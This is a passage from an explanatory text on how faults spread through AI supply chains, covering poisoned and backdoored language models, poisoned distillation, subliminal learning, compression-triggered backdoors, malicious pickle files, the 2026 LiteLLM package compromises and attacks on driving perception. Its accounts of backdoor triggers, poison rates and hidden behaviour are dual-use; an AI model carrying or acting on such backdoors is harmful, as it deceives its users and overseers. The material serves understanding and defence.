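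The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, were poison. That is a little over twice the amount that Souly and colleagues found sufficient before post-training. With 100,000 poison tokens, the backdoor was not clearly effective.

The attack that failed was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5% of the usual training data, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. The post-training data may also have mattered. The attackers took their harmful requests from a public dataset called HH-RLHF, and the safety training used safe answers from the same dataset, so it taught models to respond safely to the same kind of request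 the poison used. The sizes of California and Texas, by contrast, would seldom come up in ordinary example conversations.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports another backdoor that faded. The researchers planted it during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%), and the trigger then produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time. After DPO on clean preference data, also from HH-RLHF, the trigger no longer made a difference.

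### One public model and many targets

An attacker may be able to study a public foundation model even when a company keeps its own adapted version secret. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tried this with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Many other systems use CLIP's image encoder, the part that divides a picture into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers. If f is the list for a patch in the original picture and f′ is the list for the same patch in the altered one, the attack looks for small changes to the picture that minimise

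the sum of (f · f′) / (‖f‖‖f′‖) over all patches and network layers

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The attacker doesn't need to know what a product does with the picture, because the attack makes the description itself wrong.

The same method changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and reduced the performance of more than 20 models. Some outlined or detected objects, while others wrote captions or answered questions about pictures. Their designs differed, but they all relied on CLIP's description of the picture.

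Inheritance explains only part of this result. The attack also worked on products whose encoder had a different design, and so different parameters, from the one the attacker studied. Some of the success must therefore come from the ordinary transfer of adversarial examples between models with similar training.

### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

A derived model can also have weaknesses that its relatives lack. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared two language models at classifying PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. PowerShell is a Microsoft language for automating computer tasks. One model was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco built for security work by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The other was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own general-purpose assistant.

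Fetterman looked for the part of the network behind the decision by taking 293 pairs of similar scripts, one malicious and one benign, and swapping the network's internal values between the two scripts in each pair. Swapping the output of four components in one layer removed about 81% of Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of "malicious". The Llama assistant relied on the same layer and the same early component, though less narrowly. Foundation-Sec therefore seems to have inherited its way of recognising malicious scripts.

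On 74 unaltered pairs, Foundation-Sec was right 100% of the time and Llama 95.3%. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly, without changing what they did. Foundation-Sec misclassified 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts as benign, including all four that replaced Invoke-WebRequest, a command for fetching something from the web, with its standard abbreviation, iwr. Llama misclassified none. In the cases Fetterman traced, the inherited components still detected signs of malice, but later computation reversed their effect. Prompting Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose corrected its mistakes on the iwr scripts but caused new ones elsewhere.

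These are small samples, and most of the failures come from a few kinds of rewrite. Foundation-Sec and the Llama assistant were also both built separately from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so Meta's further training could have made its assistant more robust than the model Foundation-Sec started from. Testing the base model as well would show how much of the weakness security training added.

### Distillation

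In distillation, developers send questions to a teacher model, collect its answers and train a student model to produce the same text. A fault in the teacher reaches the student through this training data, even if the developers copy none of the teacher's parameters.

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues studied an attacker who works as a contractor and writes some of the teacher's fine-tuning examples. The attacker wanted both the teacher and the student to slip advertisements for a fictitious company, Gibble, into otherwise normal answers. The teacher was a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. The student was a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions from ten other tasks.

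In the targeted version, the attacker wrote 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the teacher's fine-tuning data), all for summarising product reviews, which was one of the student's tasks. In the untargeted version, 50 poisoned examples covered various tasks. The table gives the share of answers that contained an advertisement, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Tasks tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
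| Targeted | Review summaries | 69.4% (±9.8) | 76.9% (±7.2) |
| Targeted | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted | Tasks used for distillation | 69.2% (±5.2) | 73.6% (±4.0) |
| Untargeted | Tasks neither model had trained on | 5.6% (±2.8) | 33.4% (±6.1) |

The advertisements clearly passed from teacher to student. The paper also reports that distillation amplified them, but the evidence for this is uneven. On review summaries, the ranges for the two models overlap, so the rise from 69.4% to 76.9% could be chance. The increase on unseen tasks is much too large to be chance. The abstract gives it as 6.0 to 29.2 times across the experiments, and the introduction gives it as 5.7 to 29.2 times. In the main experiment, it was about 6.0 times (33.4 divided by 5.6).

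Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard knowledge tests, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The advertisements appeared in plain text in the teacher's answers, so a careful reader could have noticed the name Gibble.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Reading the teacher's answers does not always reveal what a student will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. They found that this effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model.

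A simplified example shows why the starting model would matter. Suppose one weight in a model affects both which digits it prefers and how often it mentions cats. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher and changes this weight to match the teacher's digits will also mention cats more often. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect digits may not affect how often it mentions cats, so training on the same numbers would not pass on the preference.

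Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original matrix of weights, W₀, unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536.

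The researchers discarded any number lists that contained other text, then trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In one experiment with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. Before training, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training, it did so in 1.0% of answers at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The best rank differed between animals, and no rank produced the effect for dolphins. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

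The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text that developers place before the user's question. The researchers trained the students with Qwen's default prompt, which includes the model's name. When they removed this prompt before asking about animals, the rank-32 student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA weights just while the model processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

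Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That is reasonable for the open models they tested, one of which, Llama 3.1, did not show it at all. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and the conclusion is less certain there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Ordinary distillation can transmit behaviour under a wider range of conditions. Chaudhari's teacher and student were different sizes, so they could not have had the same starting parameters, and the paper reports that its attack doesn't depend on LoRA.

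### Compression

Developers often *quantise* a model, which means rounding its parameters to save memory. Rounding usually changes a model's answers only slightly, but some faults appear only after it. Suppose a filter has weights of 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3 on three features, and blocks any message with a score above zero. A message with all three features scores 0.1, so the filter blocks it. If the developer rounds each weight to the nearest half, the weights become 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The same message now scores −0.5 and gets through.

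Compressing a model by rounding its weights can change its behavior in ways that tests on the original model would not reveal. This could happen by accident, but someone who publishes a model could also deliberately choose weights close to the rounding boundaries, so that the model behaves well until a user compresses it.

*Pruning*, another method of compression, removes weights. Qi's tool also removes many weights, and inheritance fell, but the tool chose weights that were irrelevant to a new task. A common form of pruning instead removes the weights closest to zero. In the poisoned spam filter, this would leave the backdoor in place, because its weight, w₃ = −4, is the farthest from zero.

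### When weaknesses fade and when they grow

The content of the later training data explains much of the difference between these cases. Safety examples contradicted the backdoor meant to produce harmful answers, and it faded. Souly's language-switching backdoor faded much further under training that contradicted it than under training on other clean text. The gibberish trigger and the false beliefs probably survived because little in post-training addressed them.

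Safety training can disable a backdoor even if its examples never contain the trigger. In the spam filter, training on messages without the nonsense word can't change w₃, but it can change the other weights. Suppose a spam message scores 3 without the word. Adding the word lowers the score to 3 − 4 = −1, and the message gets through. Training on more spam of the same kind might raise the other weights until the message scores 5 without the word. Adding the word then gives 5 − 4 = 1, and the filter blocks the message.

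A stronger backdoor, with w₃ = −10, would still work. This might help explain why safety training did not remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted those backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation.

Weaknesses grow when the student's training data repeat them. In Chaudhari's untargeted attack, 0.5% of the teacher's fine-tuning examples contained an advertisement for Gibble. The teacher then put advertisements into about 69% of its answers on the student's tasks, so roughly 3,460 of the student's 5,000 training examples would have contained one. The teacher was also trained on 9,950 normal examples, which taught it that most answers don't mention Gibble. The student had far fewer normal examples and could easily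 learn to put advertisements in all its answers.

The same reasoning explains why the targeted attack did not spread. Only one of the student's ten tasks was affected, so the student was trained on about 350 examples with advertisements and some 4,500 from other tasks without any. It could learn from these examples where advertisements belonged.

Which weaknesses a model inherits also depends on which parts of the original the developer keeps. The Swedish user unknowingly weakened the traffic-sign backdoor by replacing the layers that linked the yellow square to a wrong label. Foundation-Sec's mistakes on rewritten scripts, however, apparently came from the new training rather than a fault in the original model, so even a thorough check of that model would not have revealed them.

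### Many products on one model

When many applications rely on a few foundation models, they can all inherit any defects that survive adaptation. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) discussed this as *homogenisation* in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*.

Suppose ten applications each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. Over 1,000 days, there will be 100 failures on average (10 × 0.01 × 1,000), whether or not the applications share a component. If they fail independently, the failures are spread over about 96 days, and on almost all of those days only one or two applications fail. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If every failure comes from a model they all share, failures occur on only about ten days in 1,000, but all ten applications fail on each of those days.

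Applications that share only some of their causes of failure can still fail together. If the shared model fails on 0.5% of days, and each application's own faults make up the rest of its 1%, all ten fail together about once every 200 days. This matters most to someone who planned to switch to another application when the first failed.

Statisticians measure dependence between failures with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. With N applications that each fail with probability q, the variance of the number of failures is

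Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the ten applications, this is 0.099 if ρ = 0 and 0.99 if ρ = 1. The same bracket appears in the formula for how many independent forecasters a group of N with correlated errors is equivalent to, which is N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.679 between the errors of forecasting agents running on the same language model. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to about 10 / 7.1 = 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

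Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

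Shared origins explain part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate of agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for other factors. But one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

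More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The best models may be becoming alike, but the questions may also contribute. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the correct option and be counted as sharing an error.

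*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions about future events, their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and all three models face the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give unrelated probabilities that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

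0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86

The reported correlations could therefore arise without any shared defect. Kim's measure is better evidence because it compares which wrong answers the models chose.

Correlated errors also weaken tests in which one language model, the judge, marks another's answers. When both choose the same wrong option, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model with a closely related one may therefore miss the errors the two share.

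Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to rank job applicants. All the firms had the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, in which case careful human recruiters would also have rejected them. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that shared rankings can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people find jobs and those with offers have more choice. But if the models misjudge an applicant for the same reason, applying to another firm won't help.

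## Weaknesses in the software and hardware around the model

A model with sound parameters can still harm the company that uses it. Storing the parameters, loading them into memory and passing inputs to the model all rely on ordinary software and hardware, which have their own faults. These faults spread differently from faults in the parameters. A backdoor reaches a derived model because that model starts with the same parameters, but malicious software can reach any computer that installs it, even one that runs no model.

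### Why loading a model can run a program

The spam filter consists of a few numbers, which a file could store as a plain list of names and values. To load that file, a program only has to copy the numbers into memory.

Many models come in a format called pickle, which Python programmers use to save almost any kind of object. Some objects are more complicated than a list of numbers, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can name functions for the computer to call. Whoever writes the file chooses the functions, so loading a malicious file can start a program that copies passwords or downloads more software, with the same permissions as the person who loaded the model. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, has traditionally saved models this way. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, it has by default blocked functions that aren't on an approved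 list, but users can turn this protection off.

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, developed an alternative called Safetensors. A Safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers and their names and sizes, so it contains no instructions for the computer to follow.

### Copying the parameters into a safer file

Suppose the poisoned spam filter, with its backdoor weight w₃ = −4, comes in a pickle file that also sends the user's passwords to a stranger when loaded. An engineer copies the parameters into a Safetensors file on an isolated machine and deletes the original. Loading the new file doesn't send anyone's passwords, but w₃ is still −4, so a fraudster can get spam past the filter by adding the nonsense word. Retraining the filter instead could bring w₃ back to zero, but the original file would still send out the passwords of the next person to load it.

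The two weaknesses also need different tests. The instruction in the file runs before the filter receives any messages, so measuring the filter's accuracy can't reveal it. The learned backdoor can only change the filter's answers, so the company that just logged its new filter's answers for a month would have been safe from it. But that company would still have lost its passwords on the first day because of the instruction in the file.

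A Safetensors file stores a model's parameters but not the rules for combining them, so developers need separate code that defines the network layers. An attacker could hide a rule in that code that labels any message containing a particular nonsense word as "legitimate". Every parameter would still be correct, and changing the file format would not remove the rule. A programmer could at least find it by reading the code.

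### Flagged models on Hugging Face

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studies what happens to unsafe models after they are published. The researchers started with a database from Protect AI, a security company that scans models on Hugging Face. By January 2026 the company had flagged 16,977 models because their files could run code when loaded, their structure hid a backdoor, or they used unsafe operations during inference. The researchers searched for these models' names in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also used Hugging Face's records to find web applications that mention the flagged models and other models derived from them.

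| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 with flags of their own |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

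Their main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student (name shortened), a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads. The database flagged it because its PyTorch file can run code. They found it in 449 repositories and 82 web applications. One repository belongs to Activepieces, whose developers use the model in a plug-in and distribute their software as ready-to-run container images.

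Developers have fine-tuned this model into 24 others. Only four had moved to Safetensors, and the rest kept the older format. Several triggered warnings about their pickle files, but Hugging Face had never scanned most of them, so nobody knows how many are dangerous. They account for 11,925 of the 22,963 downloads of all 419 descendants.

The software that saves a fine-tuned model as a new file determines the file's format, so the model doesn't inherit the older format from its parent as it would a backdoor. A malicious instruction in the parent's file would run on the developer's computer when the developer loaded the parent, but the new file normally wouldn't contain it, because the software writes fresh instructions each time it saves. The 20 descendants therefore share a format that can carry malicious code, which is weaker evidence of danger than sharing the code itself.

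The figures for parents also suggest that unsafe files often first appear when someone builds a new model from an existing one. The flagged models that declare a parent have 530 parents between them, and at most 57 of those parents are flagged. So at least 473 unflagged models have a flagged descendant. Either the weakness entered when someone made the descendant, or the scanner missed it in the parent.

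Nguyen and his co-authors also examined how programmers use flagged models in 1,156 non-test Python files. The code often passed the model's name straight to a loading function. Some programmers switched on a setting that lets code from the model's page run on their computer. None of the recurring patterns included checking where the model came from or trying to clean the file. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in public code. But the method looks for frequent patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects use, and it can't detect one that a company performs before its programmers receive the model.

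The study measures opportunities for harm, not harm that occurred. A flag means that a scanner found something unsafe, and a reference means only that the model's name appears in some code. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe file poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. The most-referenced model, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is a tiny file that Hugging Face made for testing software, and programmers mainly use it for that.

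### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers can also reach a company through the programs it installs around its models. LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets an application use more than 100 language models through one interface. Some developers install it as a Python library. Others run it as a gateway, a server that forwards all of a company's requests to AI services and must hold the keys to every service it contacts. In 2026, attackers twice got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software.

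The first attack began with Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's release process ran the scanner automatically every time.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how the company believes the attack continued. The release process did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it could pick up the poisoned one. Every step ran in the same environment, which contained the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so the poisoned scanner could read passwords it did not need. The attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on 24 March, without changing its source code.

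Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent what they found to a web address that resembled the company's own.

No customer had installed Trivy through LiteLLM, because the company used the scanner to make its product but did not include it in the product. A list of every component in the finished program would not have included Trivy. In the terms of Avižienis and his colleagues, the fault spread through the creation of the system.

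SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK describes these numbers as reconstructed exposure that others still need to verify. Another company, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Neither figure measures how many companies the attackers went on to break into, since a company could be counted because one employee's test machine installed the compromised version.

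### LiteLLM in October 2026

According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, after the March attack the company moved releases to a private repository, began signing its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. It also adopted a way of publishing to PyPI that doesn't need a stored password. These measures would have made the March attack much harder, but in October the attackers got in another way.

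Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second attack to a mistake in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) retells their account in more detail:

- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental service for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
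- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the service and found an access token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The service used this token to propose changes to code, a task that needed far fewer permissions.
- With the owner's access, the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers.
- In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. It wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day.
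- On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The attacker had also changed the release process to pull code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. LiteLLM's own systems then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 containing malware. The company first suggested that the attacker had found the tokens in log files, possibly after exploiting a recently fixed vulnerability. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that some of its early assumptions were wrong and that the account of 23 October replaces them.

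The rule requiring approval from two engineers worked only if a different person controlled each account. The attacker controlled both accounts, so the second approval added little protection. Two malware detectors that miss the same files have the same problem.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if no program used LiteLLM. It looked for cloud keys, saved browser passwords and the login files of AI coding assistants, and it tried to copy AI service keys from the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud keys gave access to. The security company Wiz connected this to a known kind of fraud in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense.

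Wiz also reported about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from PyPI. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

### Who was protected each time

The two attacks exposed different groups of users, because the attackers controlled different points in the release process.

| How a user obtained LiteLLM | 24 March | 21 October |
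|---|---|---|
| Newest version from PyPI during the attack | Exposed | Exposed |
| An earlier version, already installed | Safe | Safe |
| Official public container image | Safe | Exposed if downloaded during the attack under an affected label |
| Public source code from GitHub | Safe | No malware in the official source |

In March, the attackers uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI but did not control the system that built LiteLLM's container images. That system used fixed versions of its components and did not take LiteLLM from PyPI, so it never picked up the malware. In October, the attacker controlled the build process and poisoned both the packages and the container images. The "latest" and "main-stable" labels pointed to the malicious image for about two and a half hours. Users who had chosen the container after March because it had been safe would have had no protection.

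Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected in October because it came from a separate registry. Users who had locked LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe both times. Locking works only if the chosen version is clean, so a cautious team that upgraded on the morning of 21 October would still have installed the malware. In March, people could also get LiteLLM without choosing it, as a component of another package such as a framework for building AI agents. Locking the framework's version was not enough if the framework accepted any version of LiteLLM.

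A system can use another company's service without depending on its software. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but it contacts Mistral's servers directly and never installs the package. The malware therefore could not spread through LiteLLM to its customers.

### Accidental faults in the same gateway

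Ordinary bugs can do serious damage without an attacker. On 24 August 2026, a programmer changed one line of the LiteLLM gateway to hide passwords in its records of failed requests. Each record contained a reference back to the list that held it. The new code copied the whole list instead of the reference, so the record roughly doubled in size with every retry. A one-kilobyte record would reach about 34 gigabytes after 25 doublings.

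The bug caused trouble only when the AI service kept failing, which caused the retries, and a database called Redis was unreachable, which made the gateway write out the growing record for every request. Most customers therefore never noticed it. Both conditions occurred for one customer between 7 and 9 September. One process used 61 gigabytes of memory, and thousands of users' requests failed. LiteLLM had already fixed the bug in a newer development version on 3 September, but two days later it released the affected version as stable without the fix.

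Another bug, in July, left answers unaffected, but the affected customers paid two to three times as much per day. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, normally saves money by reusing work on parts of a prompt that haven't changed. LiteLLM rearranged some prompts on their way to Amazon's cloud service, which prevented much of the reuse. A test that checked only whether the answers were correct would have missed the bug.

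### Unsafe code copied between inference servers

An inference server keeps a model in memory and answers requests from other programs. In 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several inference servers, including products from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, contained the same unsafe code. The servers accepted pickle data over a network connection. As in a model file, this data could contain code, so anyone who could send data to the connection could make the server run their own code, whatever model it held. Oligo concluded that the fault had spread because programmers copied code between projects.

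When projects copy code instead of installing it as a library, later updates to the original don't reach the copies. If ten servers use the same library, its developers can repair all ten with one update, but an attacker who controls the update can also harm all ten. Copying the code protects the servers from that attack, but each project then has to discover for itself that it has a fault, and its list of installed components doesn't show where the code came from.

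### Predictable random numbers

Machine learning programs use random numbers to set starting parameters and shuffle examples, and some also use them to protect private data. A weak random number generator can remove this protection without making the model less accurate.

Suppose two companies train a spam filter together. To keep their mail private, they exchange only the slopes from each training step. In the first section's example, a message with three links gave slopes of −1.5 for w₁ and −0.5 for b. The partner can divide the first slope by the second to get 3, the number of links in the private message.

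To prevent this, the first company adds random noise of 0.7 to the first slope and −0.4 to the second, and sends −0.8 and −0.9. The partner learns little from dividing these, which gives about 0.9. But if the partner can predict the random number generator's output, it can subtract the noise and recover the 3. The companies train on the same slopes whether or not the partner can predict the noise, so the finished filter is identical and testing it would not show that the noise had failed.

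Engineers often make random number generators predictable on purpose so they can repeat an experiment and get the same result. This is harmless when the numbers only shuffle examples, but using the same kind of generator where secrecy matters is dangerous.

### Memory faults in graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processors, which store each parameter as a row of bits (0s and 1s). A hardware fault can flip a bit, and the effect depends heavily on which one.

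A common 16-bit format stores the filter's link weight of 0.8 with ten bits for its digits and five for its scale. Flipping the least important digit bit changes the weight by about 0.0005. This moves the score of a message with four links by 0.002, which rarely changes its label. Flipping the most important scale bit multiplies the weight by 65,536, to about 52,400. A message with one link from a known sender should score 0.8 − 3 − 1 = −3.2 and get through. With the scale bit flipped, it scores more than 52,000 and the filter blocks it. As with the poisoned weight, messages without links still get the right score.

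The same kind of flip can also shrink a weight to almost zero. The weight for known senders, −3, would become about −0.00003, so the filter would treat a message from a colleague like one from a stranger.

A deep network is more vulnerable to the first kind of flip because an enormous value from one layer becomes an input to the next, where it can outweigh all the other inputs. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used an attack called GPUHammer to deliberately flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, reducing the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to below 1%. This matters most on shared cloud machines, where the attacker might be another customer using the same processor.

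The damage affects only the copy in memory. The file on disk still holds the correct parameters, so checking the file would not reveal the damage, but loading the model again would repair it. Some processors can also correct single flipped bits by storing extra check bits, though this reduces speed and uses some memory. Neither remedy would help against a backdoor that the model learned in training, because both would preserve the wrong weights.

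## How a model's error becomes, or fails to become, a harmful action

A poisoned weight or a flipped bit can make a model produce a wrong output, but how much harm that output does depends on the programs that receive it. The payment program in the invoice example acted on every label from the spam filter, so one wrong label was enough to lose money. Driving software receives many outputs a second about the same object and usually acts only when several of them agree.

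### From a missed object to a lost track

Camera-based driving software works in stages. A *detector*, usually a deep network, draws a box around each object in every video frame. A *tracker* links the boxes from one frame to the next and estimates how each object is moving. A *planner* uses these tracks to choose a path and a speed, and a *controller* turns the plan into steering and braking.

Engineers design trackers to tolerate mistakes by the detector. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two settings that do this. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in H frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes a track only after R frames without a matching box. For video at 30 frames a second, a recommended configuration is H = 6 and R = 60, so an object must go undetected for two seconds before the tracker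 drops it.

How much protection this gives depends on whether the detector's misses come singly or together. Suppose a detector misses an object in 80% of frames, and the tracker drops the object after ten straight misses. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses all of any given ten frames is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A longer approach gives more chances for ten missed frames in a row, and the probability of at least one such run within 30 frames is about 49%. Now suppose that low sun hides the object completely on 80% of approaches and never on the rest. The detector still misses 80% of frames on average, but the probability that it misses any given ten in a row is now 80%.

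Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack that only hides an object must fool the detector in more than 59 of 60 frames, or 98.3%, to defeat the recommended settings. They knew of no attack that came close. Even at that rate, an attack would often fail, because the chance of 60 misses in a row is only about 36% if misses are independent.

They also found an attack that needs far fewer errors than just hiding the car. It first makes the detector report the car's box slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the shifted box to the car's existing track and calculates that the car is moving sideways. Suppose the box shifts by 0.6 metres in one frame, which at 30 frames a second implies a speed of 18 metres a second. If the attack then hides the car for two more frames, a tracker that gave the shifted position full weight would continue the movement and place the car 1.8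 metres from its true position, about the width of a car. The real box would no longer overlap the track, so the tracker wouldn't match the two. Real trackers give each new detection only partial weight, which affects how many frames the attack needs.

In 20 video clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time. Tolerance for missed detections helps the attacker here, because the tracker keeps the false track for up to 60 frames. A parked car could seem to pull into the lane for two seconds and cause an emergency stop. A car ahead could also disappear from the tracker's output for the six frames it takes to start a new track. At 30 metres a second, the car behind would travel six metres in that time. These tests used altered video recordings, not a moving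 car.

### Whether the car still stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) traced detection errors through to a car's braking. They printed stop signs carrying patterns from published attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers, and randomly discarded stop-sign detections at the rates they had measured.

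The attack with the highest score hid the sign 71.2% of the time. Neither this attack nor any of the others made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The detection rates at each distance help to explain why:

| Distance to the sign | Detection rate, ordinary sign | Detection rate, attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
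| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The 71.2% is an average over nine stretches of road. In the five farthest stretches, the detector missed the sign even when it was unaltered, so the attack scored almost 100% there without hiding anything. In the four nearest, its average score was about 35%. The attack lowered the detection rate only in the last 10 metres, and a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop.

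The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's approach to the sign. They concentrated on the distances between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car must start braking, and changed the mix of sign sizes used to design the pattern. Earlier attacks had sampled sizes evenly, but a sign's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². A car that starts 40 metres away covers half the distance before the sign doubles in size, so most frames show a small sign.

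These changes raised the attacks' overall detector scores by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose from zero to an average of about 70%. Errors at the right distance did far more damage than the same number of errors spread along the road.

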